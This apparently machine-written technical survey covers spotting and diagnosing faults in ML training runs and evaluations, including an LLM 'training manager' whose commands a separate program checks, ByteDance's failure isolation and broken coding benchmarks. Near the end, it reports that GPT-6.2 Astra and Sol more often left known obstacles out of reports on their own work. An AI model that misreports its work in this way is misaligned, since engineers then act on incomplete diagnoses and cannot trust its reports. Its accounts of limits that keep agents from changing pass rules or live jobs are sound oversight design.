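The script misses only one fault and is right 99.9 percent of the time when the run is healthy, but faults are so rare that about five in six alarms are false. If the script applied ten separate rules, each with the same error rate, it would raise about 430 false alarms, and only 2 percent of all alarms would be real.

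*Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) applied a simple rule to 32 completed training runs of small language models, flagging any gradient more than five times the median of the previous 100. The rule flagged 4,089 of about 11.6 million updates, which is only 0.035 percent but about 128 flags per run. Every run finished normally, so as warnings of failure, all of these flags would have been false alarms.

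A stricter threshold helps if it still catches the faults. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, the script in the example would raise about four false alarms, and 68 percent of alarms would be real. Requiring two bad checks in a row helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because an unusual loss often lasts for several steps. A monitor should also count each event only once. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike ends only when z has stayed below 2 for three steps, so a loss that moves back and forth across the threshold counts as a single spike.

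A language model can then review the remaining alarms. If it dismissed nine tenths of the 43 false alarms and one of the nine real ones, eight real and about four false alarms would reach an engineer, so about 65 percent would be real. It would need about 52 calls in the month, compared with 8,640 for a model that read the log every five minutes. These error rates are assumptions, but a team can estimate its own by replaying the logs of past runs with known outcomes.

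### Faults that the curves do not show

Silent failures are more dangerous than spikes because every curve can look normal. During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the software limited the size of gradients correctly on only one GPU in each group, so copies of the same parameters on different GPUs slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating something else.

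*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a program that looks for such faults by checking invariants, rules that should hold throughout training. For example, copies of the same parameter on different GPUs must be identical.

TrainCheck learns these rules from example programs that work correctly. It records their function calls and changes to the model and optimizer, then proposes rules from general templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this function always calls that one". It keeps the rules that the recordings support and works out when each applies. For example, the rule about identical copies does not apply to a layer that the software splits between GPUs by design. During a new run, TrainCheck records only what it needs to check the selected rules and reports any violation.

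Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that tracked the loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other eight.

TrainCheck detects more errors when its examples resemble the new run. It detected the errors 76 percent of the time with five general tutorial programs chosen at random, and 82 percent of the time with two programs similar to the faulty one.

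After learning from five or six programs, TrainCheck had a false-positive rate below 2 percent on programs without known bugs. But one fault can violate many rules, and unsuitable rules add more reports. In one case, 52 of 100 reported violations were real. The other 48 were easy to dismiss because many concerned features the new model did not have. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2 percent, although some very small programs took up to 1.6 times as long. TrainCheck works only on Python code, and it interferes with a common tool that speeds up training by compiling the model.

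The examples may also share a bug with the new run. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to avoid this. The system compares each part of training with a reference that does not come from the code under test, such as the model's official files or an independent calculation. It performs most of these checks before a long run begins.

One of Plumbline's checks trains the first layers of a model for a single step, once with the team's training software and once with the model's published code. If g is the gradient from the first and g_ref the gradient from the second, the relative error is

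s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the vector. Rounding alone makes s slightly larger than zero. Wen and colleagues measure this noise in two ways, and the check fails if s is more than four times the larger result. Where they knew of no defect, s reached at most 3.44 times the noise. In the steps that failed because of a known defect, it was at least 4.35 times the noise. The gap is narrow, so another team would need to measure its own noise before using the same threshold.

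Over two months in 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. At least half of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the system's test for stable training. One framework swapped the rows and columns in some of gpt-oss-20b's parameter tables when it loaded the model. The tables were square, so the program raised no error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell. In another case, rounding left unchanged 92 percent of the sampled parameters that a training step should have updated.

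A coding agent chooses and runs Plumbline's checks but, like the manager in Wong's system, cannot change the rules for passing them. A person approves the plan and confirms each problem. The 61 problems found do not show how many Plumbline missed. Plumbline also gives no verdict without a trustworthy reference.

Simpler checks are useful while someone is still writing the model. *torchtest2* (2026) needs only the model and one batch of data, and checks basic properties such as whether the parameters change after an update.

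A GPU can also return a wrong number without reporting an error. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the developers of Google's Gemini that such errors could affect their training every one to two weeks. Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into small models. Among errors in the forward calculation, those in the part of the model that decides which earlier tokens to use did the most lasting damage, but they changed the loss only modestly at first. Their system performs this part of the calculation twice and compares the results. Together with the system's other safeguards, this check slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

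Testing the hardware in advance does not catch every faulty GPU. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that GPUs at ByteDance often passed general stress tests but then failed on particular training data. The company finds these GPUs by rerunning the exact work during which the error occurred.

### A model that adjusts a running job

An agent can also try to correct a run in progress. *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) tests a system that attempts this.

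1. The training program collects the current metrics, recent evaluations, settings, checkpoints and results of earlier interventions. It removes duplicate and invalid measurements.
2. GPT-5.4 reads this information and diagnoses the state of the run. It either does nothing or proposes a change, stating what it expects to happen and which measurements will show whether it was right.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, turns the proposal into a structured command. It does not see the metrics, and its instructions forbid it to choose a different change.
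4. An ordinary program verifies the command. Each setting has a permitted range and a limit on how far it can move at once. If the command is invalid, the models get one more attempt, and then the system does nothing.
5. The training program checks the current state again and applies the change between two steps. Training continues while the models work, and the program discards answers that arrive too late.
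6. The system records what happened next and includes it in the information for later decisions.

The models cannot directly change the training code, the task or the parameters of the model being trained. In some tests, they can return to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the old parameters but keeps the new settings, so the run doesn't resume with the settings that may have caused the problem. The verification step limits the damage from a bad decision, but it cannot show whether the diagnosis is correct.

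Rao and Advani deliberately created three bad runs. In one, a small language model trained for 10,000 steps on only 2,000 short stories, so it began to memorise them. In the other two, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the training settings made it too cautious in one run and too aggressive in the other. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Test | Bad settings | Bad settings with manager | Healthy run |
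|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, validation loss (lower is better) | 1.971 | 0.900 | 0.663 |
| Cautious robot arm, success without collision | 41.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Aggressive robot arm, success without collision | 12.1% | 76.4% | 69.5% |

The healthy language model trained on ten times as many stories, so the manager could not be expected to match it. For the robot arm, the manager used the same instructions in both tests but made different changes. In the aggressive run, it lowered the learning rate and raised the collision penalty. In the cautious run, it allowed larger updates and raised the reward for success.

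The manager changed settings in 9 of its 57 language-model decisions. In the robot tests, it intervened on 86 of 144 occasions, and its prediction came fully true for 64 of those interventions and partly true for 21. These numbers overstate its skill somewhat, because several changes could affect the same later measurements.

Remembering earlier interventions seems to help. In one aggressive run without this history, the manager intervened at all 24 opportunities and kept making the same kinds of change before it could see their effects. The arm succeeded 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent with history. This result is only suggestive because it comes from a single run.

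These tests show that a model with the right controls can recover from an obvious problem, but not that it is better than a simple rule. Rao and Advani acknowledge that ordinary early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint from before validation loss began to rise, could also have limited the damage in the language-model test. They also never let the manager supervise a healthy run, so nobody knows how often it would make one worse. This is the most important missing result, because most alarms on a real run may be false.

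### When to step in

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, F the computing wasted by acting on a false alarm, and B the computing saved by acting on a real one. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p > F / (F + B).

Suppose a run uses 512 GPUs and a real fault would otherwise go unnoticed for 12 hours. Pausing for one hour while an engineer investigates wastes 512 GPU-hours if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, the pause saves the other 11 hours, or 5,632 GPU-hours. Pausing therefore saves compute on average when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 512 / (512 + 5,632), or about 8 percent. In the false-alarm example that chance was 17 percent, so pausing at every alarm would save compute.

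Suppose the system automatically rolls the run back six hours. A false alarm would waste 3,072 GPU-hours, and a correct response would save 6,144. Rolling back therefore saves more than it wastes only if over 33 percent of alarms are real, so the system should not roll back on the first alarm. It could do so after a review that raised the share of real alarms to 65 percent. The table gives typical uses of each response.

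| Response | When it fits | Cost if unnecessary | Cost of not doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and continue | Brief spike, one bad evaluation, slow growth in memory use | Engineers' time, and alerts that people learn to ignore | A small problem grows |
| Pause | Invalid numbers, a broken invariant, reward and held-out score moving apart | Idle GPUs | More training on a damaged model |
| Roll back | Long spike without recovery, damaged parameters | Loss of good training since the checkpoint | The damage remains in the model |
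| Change settings | Known cause and a permitted remedy | A worse run, and a comparison that is no longer valid | Training continues with unsuitable settings |

Teams have become more selective about rolling back. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the developers of Google's PaLM model rolled back about 100 steps after each of roughly 20 spikes and skipped the data that triggered it. More recent systems let brief spikes pass and roll back only for long ones. Skipping data may not solve the problem. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) finds that it delayed the next failure by only a few steps.

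During training of the largest K2-Horizon model, an automatic monitor usually responded to a spike by restarting training from the latest checkpoint, which lost at most 250 steps. Engineers went back further 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. In one stretch, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and got past the problem only after someone went back another 500 steps. The team sets no limit on restarts because an engineer can tell from repeated failures that the checkpoint may be bad. An automatic alert to the engineer after three failures would provide the same information and waste less compute.

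An agent should be most cautious about changing a run's settings when the run is part of an experiment. If it lowers the learning rate in only one arm, the arms differ in more than one way. It should instead stop the run and record it as a failure, unless the plan allows the same adjustment rule in both arms. Limited changes make more sense in the main run of a production model, where the team mostly wants a good model.

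Settings that affect only speed are safer for an agent to change. In *ATTUNE* (2026), an agent looks for ways to increase throughput, and a separate program rejects any setting that would change what the model is being trained to do.

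## Diagnosing a training run that fails

An alarm shows that a run has gone wrong, but usually not why. Someone still has to find the root cause, the fault whose removal would have prevented the failure. This is easiest after a crash, because the program stops and usually leaves an error message. In a hang, the program stays alive but makes no progress, and in a slowdown it runs more slowly, often without any message. A run can also continue at full speed with damaged parameters, the kind of silent failure that TrainCheck and Plumbline check for.

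### Kinds of failure and how often they occur

The causes fall into six groups.

| Cause | Example | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Broken memory on a GPU | A crash, or wrong numbers without an error |
| Network | A fault in the software that manages the switches | A hang or a slowdown |
| Software | A calculation routine that mishandles texts of different lengths | A crash, sometimes only with certain data |
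| Data | A corrupted batch | A jump in the loss, or an invalid loss |
| Numerical instability | A number too large for its storage format | A loss that suddenly becomes NaN |
| Wrong settings | A mistake in how to split a checkpoint among GPUs | A hang |

NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Most of these examples come from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes ByteRobust, the system TikTok's owner uses to keep large training runs going.

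Large runs fail often because they have many parts. In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, the run stopped about 466 times, or once every 2.78 hours on average. If failures are independent and each GPU adds equally to the risk, the average time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. At Meta's rate per GPU, a run on 512 GPUs would stop about every four days, and a run on an eight-GPU machine about every eight months. A small team will therefore see few hardware failures, and most of its crashes will come from its own code and settings.

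ByteDance's more recent record covers all the language-model training on its platform. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 55,365 incidents in 778,135 jobs.

| Symptom | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error, from the software that runs programs on GPUs | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Deliberate restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Overloaded main processor | 6,095 | 11.0% |
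| Main memory full | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Disk full | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| Storage system unavailable or faulty | 2,280 | 4.1% |
| Network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Slowdown | 442 | 0.8% |
| NaN | 148 | 0.3% |
| Other | 1,423 | 2.6% |

Deliberate restarts make failures harder to explain. One job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 runs in ten days. At Meta's interruption rate, a job that size would have been interrupted only about five times in that period, so most of the restarts probably had other causes, such as engineers improving the code. If a run crashes just after a code change, either the new code or the machines could be the cause.

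The table counts symptoms, and one symptom can have several causes. Wan and colleagues traced three symptoms to their origin in a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program reads or writes outside its own area of memory, 41 came from the engineers' code or settings and 21 from the infrastructure. An agent that blamed the infrastructure for every illegal memory access would therefore be wrong about two times in three. The infrastructure did cause 21 of the 26 hangs and three of the four cases of NaN, though four cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

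Failures without a clear error message take much longer to resolve. When there is a message, ByteDance usually detects the failure within about a minute and locates it in 2 to 15 minutes. After a hang, the log may stay empty until a 30- or 60-minute timeout ends. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand, and more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind a silent calculation error. On 9,600 GPUs, 90 idle minutes waste 14,400 GPU-hours, enough to run 48 of Hugging Face's standard small tests.

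### Restarting before the cause is known

ByteDance therefore tries to isolate a fault before explaining it. ByteRobust replaces suspect machines with spares that have already passed checks. It works through the following steps, roughly in order of increasing effort, and stops as soon as training works again.

1. A monitor checks the network, the GPUs and the operating system every few seconds. If a GPU disappears or a disk fails, the system replaces the machine immediately. Network faults often clear up by themselves, so it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes.
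2. If the log shows a programming error in an identifiable piece of code, the system goes back to an earlier version of the code.
3. If the run crashes or the loss becomes invalid for no clear reason, the system pauses training. Depending on the error, it may test the GPUs, then the connections inside each machine, then those between neighbouring machines.
4. If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the run unchanged.
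5. If the run fails again, it removes recent code changes and restarts.
6. If that doesn't help either, it replays the job on small groups of machines to find a faulty one.

In 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, replacing machines after the checks in step 1 resolved 32.5 percent of failures. A plain restart resolved 22.7 percent, reverting to older code 9.2 percent and the replay 1.2 percent. So if an agent changes a setting, restarts the run and sees it work, the restart alone may have resolved the failure.

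The replay in step 6 finds a machine that miscalculates without reporting an error. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23, and number 13 is faulty. The system first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and runs a shortened version of the job on each group. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then forms six new groups, putting machines together if their numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six. This time the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 belongs to both failing groups. In general, with n groups of m machines, the faulty machine x satisfies

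⌊x/m⌋ = a and x mod n = b,

where a and b are the numbers of the failing groups. The solution is unique if m is no larger than n. Two rounds are enough because all groups run at the same time. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which is the usual case at ByteDance, and a fault that shows up during the replay.

A hang requires a different method. ByteRobust records the stack trace of every process, which lists the functions it is executing. Healthy machines are usually at the same point, so the system groups identical traces and treats the largest groups as healthy. In an example with 16 machines, machines 0 to 11 had finished one stage and moved on to the next. Machine 15 had stalled, and machines 12, 13 and 14 were stuck sending or receiving data. These four handled successive parts of the same copy of the model, so the system removed them all without identifying which one caused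 the hang. For a slowdown, it repeats the comparison every ten seconds for five rounds and removes the group that stands out most often.

This approach sometimes removes healthy machines. After one hang, ByteRobust removed six machines, and several days of testing showed that two of them had defective GPUs. Losing the other four for a few days wastes less compute than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during the tests. One job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its three months on productive training, and the remaining 3 percent came to about 620,000 GPU-hours.

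Fixed rules can carry out all of these steps, so a team does not need a language model to restart a run quickly. An agent is more useful for the investigation that follows, especially if the fault lies in the code or the settings and is likely to return.

### From evidence to a confirmed cause

The investigation starts by saving the evidence, because a restart can destroy much of it. The harness should keep the logs and stack traces from every machine, the exact code and settings, the list of machines, the position in the training data and the last checkpoint before the failure. ByteDance also stores every code change in a database, so engineers can see what was running at any moment.

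The agent then puts errors, metrics and changes to the system in chronological order and looks for the first abnormal event. The most noticeable error often comes later. In the hang with 16 machines, three of the four stuck machines may only have been waiting for the fourth. If a 30-minute timeout ends a hang, the first error message appears half an hour after the fault. When one GPU miscalculates, its wrong gradient enters the update for every copy of the model, so all machines soon look equally bad. It helps to work backwards from the crash to the last moment when everything was normal and examine what changed just after.

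Language models are well suited to this part of the work because they can read a great deal of text and code quickly. MiniMax describes how M2.7 responds to an alert in one of its live services. The model compares the monitoring data with the times of recent software releases and forms a hypothesis. It then queries the database, which is the important step because it tests the hypothesis, and finds that the code is missing a file that should have created an index, a structure that makes searches faster. M2.7 first creates the index without blocking the service, then submits a permanent repair.

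Before testing anything, the agent should list several possible causes and write down what each one predicts. Models can easily misdiagnose a failure, because an error message often resembles many published bug reports and a model can write a convincing explanation from that resemblance alone. Prime Intellect's weaker agents, for example, took crashes in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. People make similar mistakes. To compare models with researchers, Anthropic used 129 cases in which a skilled researcher had followed a wrong lead during an investigation, such as one into why a training run kept crashing.

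A test is useful only if the possible causes predict different results. Take an illegal memory access at ByteDance, where the odds that the code rather than the infrastructure is at fault are 41 to 21, or about 2 to 1. Reading the same error message again doesn't change these odds, because both causes produce it. Running the same code on different machines can change them a lot:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if the code is at fault / chance of this result if the machines are at fault).

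Suppose the new run would crash 90 percent of the time if the code were at fault, but only 5 percent of the time if the old machines were, because the replacements might happen to be faulty too. If the new run crashes, the odds that the code is at fault rise by a factor of 18, to about 35 to 1, or a probability of 97 percent. If it doesn't crash, the probability falls to 17 percent. The agent should prefer the test whose possible results would shift the odds most per GPU-hour.

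Next, the agent tries to reproduce the failure in the smallest and quickest version of the job that still fails. This isn't always possible, because some bugs appear only at full scale. Standard hardware tests can also miss a fault because their calculations and communication pattern differ from those of the real job. ByteRobust's replay therefore shortens the model but keeps the way each copy is split among the GPUs.

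After a repair, the agent has to show that the repair is what stopped the failures. If failures occur at random once every τ hours on average, the chance that an unrepaired run goes t hours without one is e^(−t/τ). For a fault that used to appear every 10 hours on average, this chance falls to about 3 percent after 35 hours without a failure. A temporary fault may also have gone away by itself, so a stronger check is to put the suspected cause back into a small copy of the job and see whether the failure returns.

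OpenAI used a similar check to improve the grading of SEC-bench Pro, in which models have to find and demonstrate security flaws in browser software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public grading program could not always determine whether a demonstration relied on the intended flaw, so the company added an agent that examines the model's work and checks whether repairing the intended files makes the demonstration fail. A team can test a diagnosis in the same way, by removing only the proposed cause and checking whether the training failure disappears.

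That last condition conflicts with some practices that save compute. ByteDance holds less urgent code changes until the next failure, or for about a day at most, to avoid a separate restart. If its ByteRobust system replaces a machine and updates the code in the same restart, nobody can tell which change ended the failure or caused the next one. When the machines stay the same, ByteRobust updates the code without moving the job, which leaves only one difference to examine.

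### Searching by halves

After an upgrade, the list of suspects can be long. Suppose that an upgrade changed 64 settings, that every run now crashes, and that exactly one of the new values is responsible. The agent keeps 32 of the new values and returns the other 32 settings to their old ones. If the run crashes, the culprit is among the 32 it kept. Otherwise it is among the other 32. Each further test halves the list again:

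64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

Binary search can find one faulty setting among 64 in six tests, because each test halves the number of candidates and 2⁶ = 64. Testing the settings one at a time would take about 32 tests on average and 63 at worst. The same search works on a series of code changes between the last version that ran and the first that crashed, or on a set of data files when one of them is corrupt.

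The search fails if two settings cause the crash only in combination, because once they end up in different halves, neither half crashes by itself. The agent can detect this by testing both halves in each round. If neither crashes, it keeps all the new values in one half while searching the other, then does the reverse.

Faults that appear only some of the time are a more common difficulty. Suppose the culprit crashes only half of the runs that contain it, and no other fault is present. A single crash then still proves that the culprit is in the half under test, but a single clean run proves little. If q is the chance that a run with the culprit crashes, the chance that k such runs all finish cleanly is

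(1 − q)^k.

If a group of settings causes a fault in half of runs, the chance that five repeats are all clean is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. This is the agent's risk of wrongly clearing the group after five clean repeats. If the fault appears in only one run in ten, the agent would need 33 clean repeats for the same confidence.

The risk adds up over the search. On average, the culprit is in the tested half in three of the six rounds, so with five repeats per round the whole search goes wrong about 9 percent of the time. The search takes about 21 runs on average, because the agent can stop a round at the first crash. Nine repeats per round bring the error below 1 percent and take about 33 runs. The agent should then run the job several times with only the suspected setting at its new value. If the suspect is the culprit, about half of these runs will crash. If none do, the agent probably made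 a mistake earlier and has to search again.

An agent may report that it has ruled out half of the settings after only one clean run. If the fault is intermittent, every later step may then search the wrong half. The harness can prevent this by setting the number of repeats itself, based on how often the original job crashed.

### Tens of thousands of crashing jobs

Anthropic also describes how Claude diagnosed the company's training jobs, which were crashing after an upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, some text about the incident and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, and traced the crashes to a debugging flag, a switch engineers use to look for errors. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix.

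Claude investigated the failure in about two hours, while a person was expected to take two to three days. If those days are 16 to 24 working hours, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast. The person's time is an estimate, since nobody investigated the same failure without Claude.

Claude followed most of the procedure above, including the steps that are easiest to skip. It varied one setting at a time and did not stop at a plausible explanation. The problem also suited an agent unusually well, because a crash is easy to recognize, the upgrade had narrowed down when the trouble started, and one setting was enough to cause it. Anthropic does not say how many settings Claude tested, so it is unclear whether a search by halves would have been faster. It also does not say whether the upgrade switched the flag on or the flag was already on and the upgrade made it harmful.

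Access to a live cluster was probably essential for this speed, but an agent that tests settings on running jobs can damage healthy ones. A safer arrangement lets the agent read everything and start small copies of failing jobs, but requires an engineer's approval before it changes the originals.

Agents can also catch some faults before they cause a failure. Anthropic has a Claude model review every proposed code change. When the company tested this reviewer retrospectively on earlier changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The figure covers a website rather than training runs, and Anthropic does not report how many false warnings the reviewer would have given.

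### Measured performance

A success story shows what an agent can do, but a team also needs to know how often it fails. OpenAI's first attempt to measure this was OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test built from bottlenecks in the company's own past research. OpenAI still included it in the system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. It stopped using the test in July 2026, starting with GPT-5.6, because a review had found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. A low score could therefore mean that the model was weak or that it lacked the information it needed, so the old scores are poor evidence of how well models diagnose failures.

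Its replacement consists of 41 real bugs from research experiments at OpenAI, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The test includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training tasks without knowing what to look for. OpenAI introduced the test with GPT-5.6 and reported that the model did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

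GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 78.05 percent, which matches 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 63 to 88 percent. OpenAI concluded that research debugging is "not fully solved" and placed the score below its indicative threshold for High, a level of ability in AI research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at that level that OpenAI released to the public. The High level covers AI research in general, so reaching it does not show how many of the remaining bugs the newer model can find.

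The test is the best available measure of this skill because the bugs are real and OpenAI knows the answers. However, all the bugs come from one company, and researchers had already solved each of them, so the test leaves out failures that nobody ever explained. OpenAI also does not say whether Astra gave a wrong cause for the bugs it missed or reported that it had found none, a difference that matters a great deal to a team acting on the diagnosis.

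Anthropic reports a similar figure from daily work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. But these sessions include many tasks other than diagnosis, and another Claude model judged which ones had succeeded. A judge that reads only the session could accept a convincing explanation that later proves wrong. OpenAI's test avoids that problem because the cause of each bug is already known.

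These rates are high, but the success stories still give too favourable a picture. MiniMax says its model has "on multiple occasions" helped to cut the recovery time for live incidents to under three minutes, but doesn't say how many incidents took longer. If an agent solves 78 percent of difficult bugs, a company with 100 such bugs can publish any of the 78 successes as an example and leave out the 22 failures, which also take up working time.

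A simple calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose that an engineer needs 20 hours to diagnose a failure, that the agent needs 2, and that the agent is right with probability p. When it is wrong, the engineer loses w hours on the false lead and then does the whole job. The average time is

2 + (1 − p)(20 + w) hours.

With p = 0.78 and mistakes that the engineer recognises at once, the average time is 6.4 hours, about three times as fast as an engineer alone. If each wrong diagnosis wastes 10 hours before anyone rejects it, the average rises to 8.6 hours. The agent is ten times as fast when it succeeds, as in Anthropic's example, but only two to three times as fast across all failures. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it applies a success rate from OpenAI to times like those in Anthropic's case, but it does show the value of rejecting wrong diagnoses quickly.

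The kind of failure probably explains part of the difference too. Anthropic's crash gave a clear result each time Claude changed a setting. In many research experiments, the program finishes normally but the result is wrong, so the agent first has to work out what the correct result would have been. Some of OpenAI's tasks don't tell the model what kind of problem to look for. MemDoctor's results suggest that being told about the problem makes a large difference, since the model in those tests usually missed a corrupted record when it hadn't been told the answer was wrong.

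An agent's final report can also omit the weak points of its diagnosis. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A team should therefore have the harness attach all tests and their results to every diagnosis, including runs that failed to reproduce the fault, along with any causes the agent never ruled out.

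## Explaining a poor or surprising evaluation result

A training run can finish without a fault and still produce a model that scores badly. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails, but not why. A fault in the evaluation's own settings, test machines or grading code can also lower the score of a good model.

### Checks to make before blaming the model

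*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends dealing with faults in the test environment first, because they distort any measurement of what the model can do. It makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and apply to every task, and to read individual answers later.

1. Confirm that the evaluation used the intended checkpoint, prompt format, sampling settings and harness. A quick test is to evaluate the old model again. If its score has dropped too, the cause is probably in the evaluation.
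2. Check that the test environment works. Messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied" in the logs are typical signs of trouble.
3. Check the grader. Give it the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. Then read some of the answers it rejected.
4. Count the attempts that ran into a limit on tokens, steps or time. The grader may treat an unfinished answer as a wrong one.
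5. Only then ask what the remaining failures show about the model, and separate refusals from mistakes. A model that declines a task may be able to do it.

A surprisingly high score should get the same checks, because a faulty grader can also accept wrong answers, even if the model isn't trying to exploit it.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, show how much the second check can matter. Docent is a tool from the research organisation Transluce for analysing what agents did. GPT-4o had a success rate of 68.6 percent on InterCode, a set of 79 fairly easy security puzzles in which the agent must find hidden text. Docent grouped the reasons the agent got stuck, many of which involved missing programs. After the researchers installed these programs and switched on network access, the success rate rose to 78 percent.

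The agent still failed all five attempts at 11 puzzles. Four of these were broken. Two required it to look at an image, which the harness did not allow, and two had wrong answer keys. The agent solved five more after a hint or a small correction to its work, but could not solve the last two even with help. The five it solved with help still point to real weaknesses, because a hint can give away the difficult part. But the original score greatly understated what GPT-4o could do.

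### Dividing up a six-point drop

Suppose an old model solved 350 of 500 programming tasks (70 percent) and its successor solves 320 (64 percent). The settings and environment turn out to be fine, but the grader rejects some correct answers because of their formatting, and some attempts run out of time.

The team corrects the grader and rescores both models' saved answers. It then raises the time limit and lets both models' unfinished attempts continue from where they stopped, because restarting them would also give the models a second chance at the tasks. The numbers in this example are invented.

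| Evaluation | Old model | New model | Gap | Part of the drop explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 350 (70.0%) | 320 (64.0%) | 6 points | |
| Corrected grader | 357 (71.4%) | 332 (66.4%) | 5 points | Grading errors: 1 point |
| Corrected grader, longer time limit | 360 (72.0%) | 350 (70.0%) | 2 points | Timeouts: 3 points |

The remaining two points come from real mistakes. The team also has to correct the old model's results. If it had corrected only the new model's, both models would have solved 350 tasks, and the drop would seem to have disappeared. How much of the drop each fault explains also depends somewhat on the order of the repairs, because one attempt can suffer from both faults.

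Even the last two points may be chance. Suppose that after both repairs, 25 tasks are solved only by the old model and 15 only by the new one. If the models are equally good, the difference between these two numbers has a standard error of about the square root of their sum, so

z = (25 − 15) / √(25 + 15) ≈ 1.6.

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the team needs more tasks or repeated attempts before it looks for a weakness in the new model. The team also has to decide how to interpret the timeouts. If users will work under the old time limit, a slower model is worse for them, and those three points are a real loss.

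### When the test is at fault

Even a widely used benchmark can have a bad grader. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. Experienced engineers screened the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description did not specify. The other seven had various problems.

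One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so many correct solutions fail. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three separate problems. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. Still, the 82 tasks with flawed tests make up 16.4 percent of the whole set. The best model at the time scored 80.9 percent, so it failed 19.1 percent of the tasks, and flawed tests could account for most of those failures.

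The score can also be too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description left out. The model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the tasks or their solutions, which suggests that all three had seen some of them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

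It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers identified 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so accept incomplete solutions. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the tasks in the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the review by agents.

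Agents are therefore useful for finding bad tests, but they miss some that people catch. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws that the filter missed. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score come from broken tasks.

### Why a team needs the full record

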